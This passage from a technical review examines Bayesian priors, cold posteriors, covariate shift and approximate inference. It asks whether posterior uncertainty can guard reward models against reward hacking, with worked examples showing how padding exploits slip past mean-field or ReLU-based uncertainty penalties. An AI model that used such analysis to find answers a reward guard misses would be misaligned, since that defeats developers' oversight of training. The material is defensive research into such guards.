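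The table shows the posterior standard deviation of μ for 100 originals with ten copies each, when σ² = s² = 1 and the prior is flat.

| How the copies count | Power η on each copy | Standard deviation of μ |
|---|---|---|
| As ten independent observations | 1 | 0.045 |
| Correctly | 0.18 | 0.105 |
| As one observation (the usual practice) | 0.10 | 0.141 |

Treating the augmented copies of an image as independent makes the posterior less than half as wide as it should be, and correcting the likelihood takes a warm temperature of 5.5. The usual practice of counting each image once makes the posterior about a third too wide, and the correction is a cold temperature of 0.55. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to this usual practice, because researchers then needed a temperature below 1 to restore the missing evidence.

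The counting in the example is correct, but the example leaves out the reason for using augmentation. The 100 originals alone would give a standard deviation of 0.100, so the noisy copies contain slightly less information about μ than the originals. Real augmentation helps because it trains a network to ignore certain changes.

For regression, Bachmann and colleagues treat the error in a copy's label as the original's error plus the change in the true function's value caused by the alteration. If the alteration doesn't change that value, all the copies have the same error and together count as one observation. In more complex cases, they conjecture that T* lies somewhere between 1 and K. A single temperature can then reduce the miscounting but not remove it, because the copies of some images are more alike than those of others.

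Bachmann and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-20 support this account. They built a version of the network whose output changes little when an image is flipped or rotated by 90 degrees. Adding 90-degree rotations to the augmentation made the best temperature noticeably colder for the ordinary network but barely changed it for the more symmetric one. In an even more symmetric network, counting 150 copies as a single observation was almost optimal, but this was no longer true once they added random rotations of 10 degrees, which the architecture did not handle symmetrically.

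Preference data can cause the same kind of miscounting. The Bradley–Terry likelihood of a comparison does not change when the two answers swap places, so a dataset that includes both orders counts every judgment twice. If a judge ranks four answers and a developer splits the ranking into six pairs, misreading one answer can affect three of those pairs. As with the labels copied four times, the posterior becomes too narrow and needs a power below 1. The cold temperatures that helped on CIFAR-10 would narrow it further.

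### Label noise and averaged predictions

Kapoor and colleagues connect the cold posterior effect to the likelihood's assumptions about label errors. They start with a simplified case in which every combination of class probabilities for an image is equally plausible before the label is seen. With C classes, seeing one label raises the expected probability of that class to only 2/(C + 1). For 100 classes this is about 2%, even if the label is almost certainly right. A likelihood temperature of 1/100 counts the label 100 times, which raises the expected probability to 50.5%.

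Standard image benchmarks have few labeling errors, so Kapoor and colleagues argue that a cold posterior describes our beliefs about their labels better than T = 1 does. Augmentation makes T = 1 match those beliefs even less well, because raising the likelihood to the power 1/K softens it and makes the labels look less reliable.

They also built the belief in clean labels into a noisy Dirichlet model, which adds a prior that favors confident predictions on the training images without favoring any particular class. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard likelihood performed best at T = 0.001. The noisy Dirichlet model had roughly the same accuracy at every temperature, and T = 1 was close to optimal.

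This is good evidence that the standard likelihood assumed too much label noise for CIFAR-10, but it gives no general reason to cool a posterior. Two people comparing similar answers will often disagree, so a reward model's likelihood should allow for noisy labels. Cooling its posterior as if the labels were clean would make the model overconfident.

Nabarro and colleagues asked whether a valid likelihood would remove the effect. The usual treatment of augmentation does not define a valid likelihood, because the probabilities it implies for the labels need not sum to one. They instead averaged the network's predictions over eight augmented copies of an image and compared the average with the image's single label. They could compute this likelihood exactly if they fixed the eight copies before training, and they used a close lower bound when the copies were random.

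The network's outputs for the copies can be averaged as scores or as probabilities. Suppose a network with two classes gives one copy the scores (10, −10) and another copy (−1, 1). Averaging the scores gives (4.5, −4.5), which puts the probability of the first class above 99.9%, while averaging the probabilities puts it at only 56%. Nabarro and colleagues tried both methods, each with fixed and with random copies. Cooling improved the predictions in every combination except averaged scores with fixed copies, which performed worst overall.

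Nabarro and colleagues confirmed that the effect is minimal without augmentation. Unlike Izmailov and colleagues, they suggest that this could be an artifact of using the wrong model, since augmentation makes networks more accurate and a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth. Bachmann and colleagues reply that the averaging model treats the altered copies as hidden causes of the original image, even though the copies come from the original.

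### Curation, the prior and underfitting

Before the dispute over augmentation, Aitchison (2020) suggested that the usual likelihood includes a label as one judgment even when several people agreed on it. Suppose a dataset includes an image only if S people independently agree on its label. The label then represents S judgments, so its likelihood should be raised to a power of about S. This looks like a cold posterior if the label is counted only once.

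Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested curation, augmentation and the prior separately in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. Without augmentation, T = 1 was close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both datasets were curated, so ordinary curation did not produce the effect there. Noci and colleagues could produce it by imposing artificial curation, but curation doesn't seem to explain the original result.

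To test the prior, Noci and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the data. The log-likelihood is a sum over all n examples, while the log-prior enters only once, so the prior has more influence when n is small. If a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect, the effect should be stronger on smaller subsets. Aitchison's theory predicts the same best temperature at every size, because each label still represents the same number of people. The results strongly linked the effect to the prior. Since each of the three factors could produce the effect alone, Noci and colleagues expect no simple fix.

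They also cite Adlam and colleagues (2020), who found a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression when the model overestimated the noise in the data. Sampling error cannot be the cause there, because Gaussian process regression has an exact formula for the posterior.

Better priors helped only in some settings. Noci and colleagues summarize experiments by Fortuin and colleagues (2021), who replaced the Gaussian prior with heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, and with correlated priors, under which neighboring weights in an image filter tend to be similar. In fully connected networks, heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, the type normally used for images, heavy-tailed priors could remove the effect but improved performance less. Correlated priors improved the performance of convolutional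 networks without weakening the effect, and Nabarro and colleagues report that these priors strengthened it in a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

Kapoor and colleagues are more skeptical of this evidence. They note that neither type of prior removed the effect from convolutional networks with data augmentation, and that in the fully connected networks the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy.

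A prior that works better can thus have a larger cold posterior effect, so the size of the effect is a poor score for the quality of a prior. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting*, offer an explanation that covers all of these causes. They prove that misspecification produces the effect only when the standard posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely. Part of the reason is visible in a short calculation. For a posterior with power η on the likelihood,

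d/dη (average log-likelihood of the training data) = variance of that log-likelihood across the posterior.

Raising η never worsens the average fit to the training data, because a variance cannot be negative. It can improve predictions on new data only if the original fit was too loose. An overestimate of label noise, a power of 1/K on the copies, or a prior that favors poor functions can each make the fit too loose.

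A misspecified model can also cause the opposite problem, a posterior that concentrates too quickly. Wenzel and colleagues mention earlier statistical work that recommended temperatures above 1 to prevent this. The cold optimum on image benchmarks therefore does not show whether a reward model's posterior is too concentrated or too spread out.

### Where the findings conflict

The studies largely agree that on CIFAR-10, cooling helps considerably with the usual augmentation and very little without it. They disagree most clearly about IMDB, where the network used no augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues found that temperatures well below 1 worked best, while Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best with the same architecture. Noci and colleagues cite Wenzel's result as evidence that cooling can help without augmentation, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Izmailov's as evidence that the benefit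 disappears.

The two experiments used very different priors as well as different samplers. Wenzel and colleagues set the prior precision to λ = 1, whereas Izmailov and colleagues used a value between 40 and 50. Cooling the whole posterior to temperature T divides the precision of a Gaussian prior by T, from λ to λ/T. At T = 1/40, which is within the range that worked best for Wenzel and colleagues, their prior therefore had a precision of 40. That is close to the value in the HMC experiment, where no cooling was needed. Some of the benefit they saw from cooling may have come from the tighter prior.

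This explanation is uncertain because cooling to T = 1/40 also counts every review 40 times, and because Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy at T = 1 varied little over a wide range of prior scales. Comparing temperatures with HMC at λ = 1 would help separate the prior's influence from the sampler's.

Kapoor and colleagues removed the effect by repairing the likelihood, while Nabarro and colleagues still saw it after a repair that addressed a different problem, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Averaging predictions over copies makes the label probabilities sum to one, but the resulting likelihood can still give the data too little weight because it keeps the standard assumption about label noise, which Kapoor and colleagues changed.

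The disagreement over Gaussian priors is partly about what makes a prior good. Wenzel and colleagues judged their prior by the networks it generates before training, which were implausible. Izmailov and colleagues looked at predictions after training and found few problems. On IMDB, a Gaussian prior gave 86.6% accuracy, a mixture of two Gaussians 86.3% and a heavier-tailed logistic prior 86.9%, differences small enough to be mostly noise. Both judgments can be right, because training data can correct a prior's bad predictions on familiar kinds of reviews and images while the prior still determines predictions on other inputs.

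### Test accuracy and posterior width

All of these comparisons evaluate predictions on data that resemble the training set. A guard against reward hacking depends on how wide the posterior is at answers that a search has selected for their high scores, and good test-set performance is weak evidence of that width. In the earlier quality-and-length example, two priors gave almost identical predictions for ordinary ratings, but switching from one to the other reversed the guard's decision about padding.

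Measurements by Izmailov and colleagues suggest that large networks also leave room for the prior to influence the result. After training, most individual weights had a posterior standard deviation close to their prior one, even though the network classified nearly 90% of the test images correctly. This does not show how uncertain the outputs are, because many changes to the weights cancel out or have no effect on familiar inputs.

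The finding that accuracy barely depends on the scale of the prior is also unlikely to carry over to rewards. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a prior with large variance already makes the sampled networks extremely confident, so increasing the variance further hardly changes their predicted probabilities. Unlike probabilities, rewards have no upper limit. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 9.2 points gives a preference probability of 99.99%, and doubling the lead raises it by only about 0.01 percentage points. Doubling every score in every sampled model would not change the predicted winner of any comparison, but it would double the standard deviation that the guard subtracts.

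Test performance also cannot reliably distinguish a temperature, which cools the whole posterior, from a power, which cools only the likelihood. Bachmann and colleagues got the same best temperature with both, and Kapoor and colleagues found the cold posterior effect with both. The choice matters for the guard because only the temperature narrows the posterior in directions with no data. At T = 0.0001, where Wenzel and colleagues' networks still beat ordinary training, every standard deviation of a roughly Gaussian posterior would be 1% of its size at T = 1. The penalty would therefore almost disappear unless a developer raised k to match.

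The HMC samples gave the best predictions on clean CIFAR-10 images but lost that advantage when Izmailov and colleagues corrupted the images. A temperature or prior chosen for test accuracy therefore needs a separate check on unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the resulting uncertainty estimates.

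## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and in exploration

The HMC networks can lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. They classified 44% of the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while ordinarily trained networks classified 69% correctly. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this loss to the uncertainty that the guard relies on. Covariate shift means that the inputs change after training while the correct label for each input stays the same.

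### Weights that the training data never test

Their simplest example uses MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every training image, which gives them the value zero. A weight w attached to such a pixel only ever multiplies zero, so the likelihood is the same whatever w is. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, then

posterior(w, other weights) = prior(w) × posterior(other weights).

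The weight w keeps its full prior spread however many digits the network is trained on, so each network sampled from the posterior has a different random value for it. Ordinary training selects the single most probable setting, which for w is zero because the prior peaks there. If noise later brightens the corner pixel, the ordinary network's output barely changes, while in each sampled network the pixel adds a random amount to the calculations.

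The same argument covers any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant throughout training, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, it applies to sums within the patch that a filter covers. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed the prediction by showing that the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Noise in the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the sampled networks but not the ordinary one, whereas noise in the 50 with the most variation affected both about equally.

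The table gives accuracy on MNIST for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The mean-field column refers to a low-compute approximation that replaces the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight.

| Test images | Ordinary training | HMC | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% | 82.2% |
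| Rescaled | 77.6% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.9% |
| Striped | 34.1% | 34.8% | 47.7% |

The differences depend on the type of corruption. Noise disturbs every input direction, including those that were constant in training, while shifting an image leaves its small patches mostly unchanged. On brightened and foggy digits, the accuracy of convolutional networks sampled with a heavier-tailed prior fell to chance, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but reduced accuracy on brightened and striped digits, and average accuracy changed little.

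The mean-field approximation handles noise better than HMC partly because it leaves out some of the uncertainty. It treats the weights as independent, so it cannot be narrow along one combination of two weights and wide along another, and it tends to be narrow along both. In the earlier quality-and-length example with λ = 0.25, it would cut the standard deviation for padding from 1.41 to 0.06 per unit of length, so the guard would accept the padding.

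### When the lost accuracy is useful uncertainty

The random weights that undermine the robust predictions Izmailov and colleagues wanted can help a guard against reward hacking. In a model that is linear in its parameters, such as the weighted-sum reward, a direction absent from training adds its full prior variance to the prediction. If the prior has mean zero, the mean prediction doesn't change. This is close to ideal for a guard, because the new direction adds an uncertainty penalty but no predicted reward.

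Networks with hidden layers lose this protection, since the new feature can also change the mean. Suppose a hidden unit uses the common ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the weight on a new feature still has a standard Gaussian prior, a large feature value c adds about 0.40c to the unit's output on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58c. If ten such units each feed into the reward with a weight of +1, the averages add up while the independent errors partly cancel, so the predicted reward rises by 4.0c and its standard deviation by only 1.8c. A guard with k = 1 would then favor a feature that appeared in no training example. Widening the prior doesn't help, because it scales the mean and the standard deviation equally. This is an unfavorable case, since outgoing weights of mixed sign would cancel much of the rise, but Bayes' rule doesn't exclude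 it.

The classification results also don't establish how reliable the networks' uncertainty estimates were. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the posteriors of small networks had better average log-likelihood and calibration than networks trained the ordinary way. But the posteriors did worse than those networks on the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, and much worse than ensembles under strong corruption generally.

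To restore accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that depends on the training inputs, though not on their labels. For first-layer weights, their EmpCov prior is

Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance αΣ + εI,

where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale, and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance σ², the weights have prior variance ασ² + ε. If the inputs never vary in that direction, only ε remains. In a convolutional network on MNIST, this raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It did little for brightened or foggy digits, which needed another prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero.

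*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) describes EmpCov equivalently as keeping an ordinary Gaussian prior and shrinking each input, before the network processes it, along the directions that varied little in training. This almost removes whatever is new about an input. With ε = 0.0001, a new direction of length one would contribute a standard deviation of only 0.01 to a weighted-sum reward. This is right if the novelty is harmless noise, but if it ruins an answer, the reward model neither lowers the answer's score nor shows the higher uncertainty that a guard relies on.

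EmpCov also fails when a misleading feature varies a lot in training. Izmailov and colleagues gave each training digit ten extra pixels that revealed its label, a clue missing from the test digits. The fully connected network was 90.8% accurate with the Gaussian prior but 87.0% accurate with EmpCov, which allowed large weights on the added pixels because they varied so much.

### How a prior determines where variance grows

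In these examples the unused weights at least keep the posterior wide. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, asked whether a correctly computed posterior must be wide away from the data. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs unlike the training data. In their opening thought experiment, only two functions are possible, and they differ everywhere. Once the data have identified the true one, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from every example. High variance on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to come from the prior.

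For very wide networks, they could calculate this effect exactly. The output of a network is a sum over its hidden units. If the weights are random and independent, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/width, the outputs at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the width grows. The prior is then a Gaussian process, which is fully described by its mean, here zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The architecture and the scale of the weights determine the kernel. After training on inputs X with noise variance s², the posterior variance at a new input x is

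k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + s²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

The first term in this formula is the prior variance at x, and the rest is how much the training inputs reduce it. The labels do not appear, so the kernel and the locations of those inputs determine where the model is uncertain.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−|x − x′|² / 2l²), behaves as a guard would need. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere, and a training input reduces the variance only within a distance of roughly l. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms has a different kernel. Up to a constant factor, it is

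k(x, x′) = |x| |x′| (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ) / π,

where φ is the angle between the two inputs. Its prior variance is zero at the origin and grows with the square of the distance from it. Doubling an input doubles the network's output, so one training input reveals the function along the whole ray from the origin.

D'Angelo and Henning tested both types of kernel on data arranged in two concentric rings, with no data in the center or in the gap between the rings. The RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in both empty regions, but the ReLU networks did not. A simplified calculation along a single ray shows why, using training inputs at distances 3.5 and 8.5 from the center, a noise variance of 0.02, l = 1, and the ReLU kernel above.

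| Distance from center | Training input there? | Standard deviation, RBF | Standard deviation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3.5 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 6 | No | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 8.5 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 20 | No | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The ReLU model predicts a lower standard deviation in the empty gap than at the outer training input, so any threshold on standard deviation that accepts all the training inputs also accepts the gap.

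Real networks have finite width, so D'Angelo and Henning also ran HMC on small ones, using 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty closely resembled that in the infinite-width calculation. Networks with cosine activations, whose kernel is close to the RBF kernel, had high uncertainty away from the clusters, but ReLU networks again did not reliably show this. In another test, they changed only the scale of the weight prior. Both versions fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainties elsewhere.

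A prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. When the data came from a sine wave, a kernel that assumed periodic functions had about half the test error of the RBF kernel, 0.014 compared with 0.029. Its posterior variance also stayed small far beyond the data. The small variance is justified if the pattern continues, and a developer who builds correct knowledge into a reward model's prior would want the same. But the variance would be just as small if the pattern broke down outside the training range.

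The evidence from images is weaker. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) say in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, an earlier version of the work, that computing limits restricted them to low-dimensional problems. The later paper adds exact calculations for pairs of MNIST digits, with photographs of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. It scores detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (0.5 is chance). The ReLU kernel scored 0.995, while the RBF kernel scored between 0.893 and 0.990 depending on l. With other digits as the unfamiliar inputs, both scored around 0.88. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that the RBF kernel loses its advantage because ordinary distance is a poor measure of similarity between images.

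So a kernel that fails on rings may still detect images of clothing as unfamiliar. But D'Angelo and Henning also searched planes drawn through several images for the points of lowest uncertainty, and found that these barely resembled digits. This test is closer to what a guard against reward hacking faces, since a search does not choose its inputs at random. They recommend generating inputs where the model is most certain and checking whether they look like the training data. A developer could test a reward model the same way, by searching for answers with low posterior variance and reading them.

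### Where detection works

Other experiments found that posterior uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs well, in some cases even with little training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits and tested them on clothing, Japanese characters, other alphabets and letters in unusual fonts. They measured uncertainty by mutual information, which is high when the sampled networks disagree about the label. With 5,000 training digits, mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.95 across the four sets, compared with 0.79 for the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions. The two networks had similar accuracy on familiar digits (97.9% and 97.0%), so better classification is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

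However, Raina and Schmah used a nonstandard posterior, a mean-field approximation in which they multiplied the term that keeps it close to the prior by 0.1. If the likelihood term covers the full dataset, this has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power η = 10. They also tuned the prior, which was a mixture of two Gaussians.

Mutual information did much worse when Raina and Schmah took a network already trained on a larger image collection and trained it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Its average AUROC was 0.69, while the entropy of the averaged predictions, which also includes noise in the labels, reached 0.91. They attribute the drop to the simple Gaussian prior in that experiment. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because the images, the architecture and the earlier training changed along with the prior. The drop is worrying for a guard that relies on disagreement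 among sampled models, which is what mutual information measures.

The network that Ancell, Bennett and colleagues used in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) is the closest match to a reward model because it predicts a single number, the brightness of an event in a synthetic image. They gave every weight an independent standard Gaussian prior, sampled the network 100 times for each image and took the standard deviation of the predictions. Their rule flags an image if this standard deviation exceeds the 95th percentile for familiar validation images, so it wrongly flags about 5% of familiar images.

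The rule flagged more images as Ancell and colleagues replaced more pixels with black or white, or blended in more of an unrelated photograph. It performed about as well as a separate network they trained to recognize images from outside the dataset. As the training set grew from 100 to 60,000 images, detection improved and prediction errors fell, so they saw no trade-off between detection and accuracy. But the standard deviation was highest for ordinary images of medium brightness, which were more varied than the others. A reward model could likewise penalize a legitimate but diverse type of answer more than a narrow, repetitive one.

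Results elsewhere are weaker. In one comparison in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), several approximate posteriors scored between 0.61 and 0.64, and an ensemble scored 0.66. The standard deviation of the predictions worked about as well as mutual information there, so the choice of measure does not explain the low scores.

Even if a guard detects most exploits, a search may still find one that it misses. Suppose best-of-n sampling draws 1,000 answers, of which 50 exploit an error in the reward model, and the guard independently catches each exploit 95% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If exploits have the highest learned rewards, best-of-n will select one. These experiments used images chosen in advance, so their scores do not include this effect.

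### An agent that explores by its posterior

Reinforcement learning offers a test in which the width of the posterior affects what an agent does. In Q-learning, a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. A Bayesian agent keeps a posterior over the network's weights. It can explore by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one network from the posterior, for a while takes the actions with the highest Q-values under that network, and then draws another. Where the posterior is wide, the action with the highest Q-value differs between draws, so the agent tries different actions.

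van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, ran such an agent at T = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and on Deep Sea, where the reward lies at the end of one long sequence of correct moves. Cooling the posterior should be risky here, because an overconfident agent may stop exploring before it finds the best action.

Van der Vaart and colleagues found that scores on MinAtar rose as the temperature fell, even in Breakout, where they had tuned the agent's settings at T = 1. T = 0 also did better than the full posterior on Deep Sea, which specifically tests exploration. The agent at T = 0 was still an ensemble of ten networks, each moving toward a single best set of weights, so their predictions could differ. Data augmentation explained much of the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10, but it cannot explain these results because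 the experiments did not use it.

Van der Vaart and colleagues then changed the prior. They trained ordinary Q-networks on 18 tasks and found that the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian and that a Laplace distribution fit them much better. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation clearly improved the agent at T = 1, without any retuning. A more flexible prior, made by fitting a distribution with 11 adjustable parameters to each layer's weights from tasks outside MinAtar, did better still. With it, the agent at T = 1 performed almost as well as at T = 0 in Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix. Neither new prior had much effect at T = 0, which suggests that they helped by improving the posterior's spread and not just the best single network.

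The likelihood was wrong as well. Q-learning compares each prediction with the reward received plus the predicted value of the next state, and the standard likelihood assumes that the differences are Gaussian. Statistical tests rejected both this assumption and a logistic alternative in all 19 environments examined. The distribution of the differences also varied greatly between environments and changed during training.

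Fitting the likelihood to differences recorded from a trained agent largely removed the cold posterior effect. T = 1 then beat T = 0 in every MinAtar game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But all of these agents performed much worse than those with only the learned prior. The fitted likelihood has a sharp peak, which van der Vaart and colleagues believe makes it hard to optimize.

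Game scores depend on the quality of both the predictions and the uncertainty, so they are limited evidence about either one. A colder posterior may have scored higher because it predicted values better, even if its uncertainty was worse. The learned prior is stronger evidence that Bayesian uncertainty can help guard against reward hacking, because it shows that developers can use information about weights from other tasks on a new one. These experiments do not test whether such a prior makes a reward model uncertain about exploits.

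### False alarms and missed hacks

An exploring agent adds a bonus for uncertainty and the guard subtracts a penalty for it, so the same error in the prior affects them in opposite ways. When the posterior is too wide, the agent wastes time on poor actions and the guard rejects good answers. A posterior that is too narrow can keep the agent from ever trying the best action, and the guard then accepts exploits as if the data supported them.

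Changing the overall width of the prior trades one error for the other. Consider a weighted-sum reward with 1,000 feature directions that no comparison has tested. A good answer in an unfamiliar style moves by 0.05 along each of them, while an exploit moves by 1 along a single direction. With prior precision λ, these movements contribute the following standard deviations:

good answer: √(1,000 × 0.05²) / √λ = 1.58/√λ,

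exploit: 1/√λ.

With k = 1 and λ = 1, the guard deducts 1.58 points from the good answer and 1 from the exploit. At λ = 100 it deducts only 0.16 and 0.10, so an exploit with a learned advantage of half a point gets through. The good answer receives the larger penalty at every λ, and changing k or the temperature doesn't change the ratio between the two penalties. For the exploit to receive the larger penalty, the prior would have to be wider along the exploit's direction than along the harmless ones. Setting such a prior requires knowing which unfamiliar features judges would care about, and the existing comparisons don't contain that information.

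Exploration can correct some of these mistakes on its own. If a wide posterior leads an agent to try a bad action, the agent sees the result and its estimate improves. When a guard rejects a good answer, that answer gets no new judgment, so the false alarm can continue indefinitely. A missed hack can also persist, because the learned reward counts it as a success. Developers can correct both errors by sending judges the highest-scoring accepted answers along with a sample of the rejected ones.

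## Experiments with affordable approximations to the posterior

Most of the evidence so far comes from exact formulas or long sampling runs. Neither is practical for a posterior over all the weights of a large reward model, so developers use approximations that need less compute. An approximation can change the posterior's width at an unfamiliar answer more than a different prior would, and the change may not show up in ordinary test scores.

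### Three kinds of approximation

Mean-field variational inference, the approximation with an independent Gaussian for each weight, adjusts the means and variances to bring the combined distribution q as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by KL(q ‖ posterior). This is equivalent to maximizing

average log-likelihood under q − KL(q ‖ prior).

The method needs only two numbers per weight. Bayes by Backprop is the standard version, and IVON is a newer one that works much like an ordinary training algorithm.

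The Gaussian in the Laplace approximation has covariance H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the negative log-posterior at the trained weights. H has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store for a large network. Some versions keep only the diagonal, and others cover only a few of the weights. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the approximation to the last layer of a trained reward model. Laplace-LoRA applies it to the adapter weights. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), this improves calibration in fine-tuned language models. The linearized version also replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights. The variance of an output is then J H⁻¹ Jᵀ, where J is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. This is the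 earlier formula for a weighted-sum reward, with J in place of the features.

Particle methods represent the posterior with a handful of complete networks. The members of a plain ensemble train independently, so they can learn similar functions. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) and Wasserstein gradient descent (WGD) add a repulsive force, so each step moves a network toward higher posterior probability and away from the others. Networks with very different weights can make the same predictions, so function-space versions push the outputs apart instead of the weights. This repulsion acts only on the inputs where the method compares outputs, so it doesn't guarantee disagreement on other inputs.

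### Prior families and temperatures on image benchmarks

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven methods of approximating the posterior. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. They used Gaussian priors and three families with heavier tails, the Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy. They varied the temperature from T = 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and ran each combination three times.

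For a given method and dataset, the four priors gave nearly the same results at every temperature. The method and the temperature usually mattered much more, as the table shows.

| Method | Cold posterior effect | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field (Bayes by Backprop, IVON) | Pronounced | Weakest, even at the best temperatures |
| Linearized Laplace, diagonal H | Varied | Low accuracy and poor calibration, but good log-likelihood |
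| SVGD and WGD on weights | Weak | Strong, often matching or beating ordinary training |
| SVGD and WGD on outputs | Slight | Strong, often matching or beating ordinary training |

The Laplace result is the least clear. Cheng and colleagues describe the cold posterior effect for Laplace as pronounced when reporting the experiments but mixed in their conclusion. The log-likelihood and calibration curves also have a spike, which they attribute to choosing the training settings by validation accuracy.

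That tuning rule applied to every method, so the comparison may favor settings that classify well over those that estimate uncertainty well. The tuning budget was small, and the Laplace approximation ran only with priors whose curvature the software could handle. Cheng and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple priors with fixed hyperparameters, and that structured or learned priors might behave differently. They recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature, and then comparing simple prior families.

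The fixed hyperparameters are the most important limitation for a guard against reward hacking. In the quality-and-length example, the guard's decision about padding changed with λ, which sets the scale of the prior. These experiments changed the shape of the prior's tails but not its scale, and they measured performance only on familiar kinds of images.

### Why priors mattered more under sampling

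In earlier sampling experiments, heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks and correlated priors improved convolutional ones. Architecture therefore explains part of the apparent conflict, since Cheng and colleagues used convolutional networks and tested no correlated prior. Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, that the priors performed very similarly in convolutional networks at T = 1.

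The approximation probably explains some of the rest. The priors gave increasingly different results as the temperature fell under sampling, but not under the methods that need less compute. Fortuin and colleagues also repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with mean-field inference and found that all the priors performed alike. They suggest that the prior can have little effect under such a restrictive approximation, though they did not test this.

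The approximation can erase a prior's shape. For example, if the data provide no information about a weight, its exact posterior is its prior. If that prior is a standard Cauchy distribution, the variance is infinite, and the guard would reject any answer that depends on the weight. Mean-field inference replaces the Cauchy with the closest Gaussian, which has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Tests on familiar images may never reveal this substitution, but it could determine whether the guard accepts an exploit.

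### Where mean-field inference misplaces the variance

Statisticians usually describe mean-field inference as overconfident. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that this is only partly right for linear regression with a Gaussian prior and known noise. The approximation finds the correct posterior mean. It gives each weight the variance

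1 / (the weight's diagonal entry in the posterior precision matrix),

which is the variance the weight would have if all the other weights were known. The exact variance also includes the uncertainty that comes from not knowing them.

In the quality-and-length example with λ = 0.25 and 1,000 ratings, the posterior precision matrix is

[250.25 250; 250 250.25].

Each weight has an exact posterior standard deviation of 1.41, because the ratings determine only the sum of the two weights. Mean-field inference gives √(1/250.25) = 0.063, which is the standard deviation the weight on length would have if the weight on quality were known. The table shows the consequences for a guard with k = 1.

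| | Ordinary answer (quality 1, length 1) | Padding (length t only) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.00t |
| Exact standard deviation | 0.063 | 1.41t |
| Mean-field standard deviation | 0.089 | 0.063t |
| Penalized reward, exact | 1.94 | −0.41t |
| Penalized reward, mean-field | 1.91 | +0.94t |

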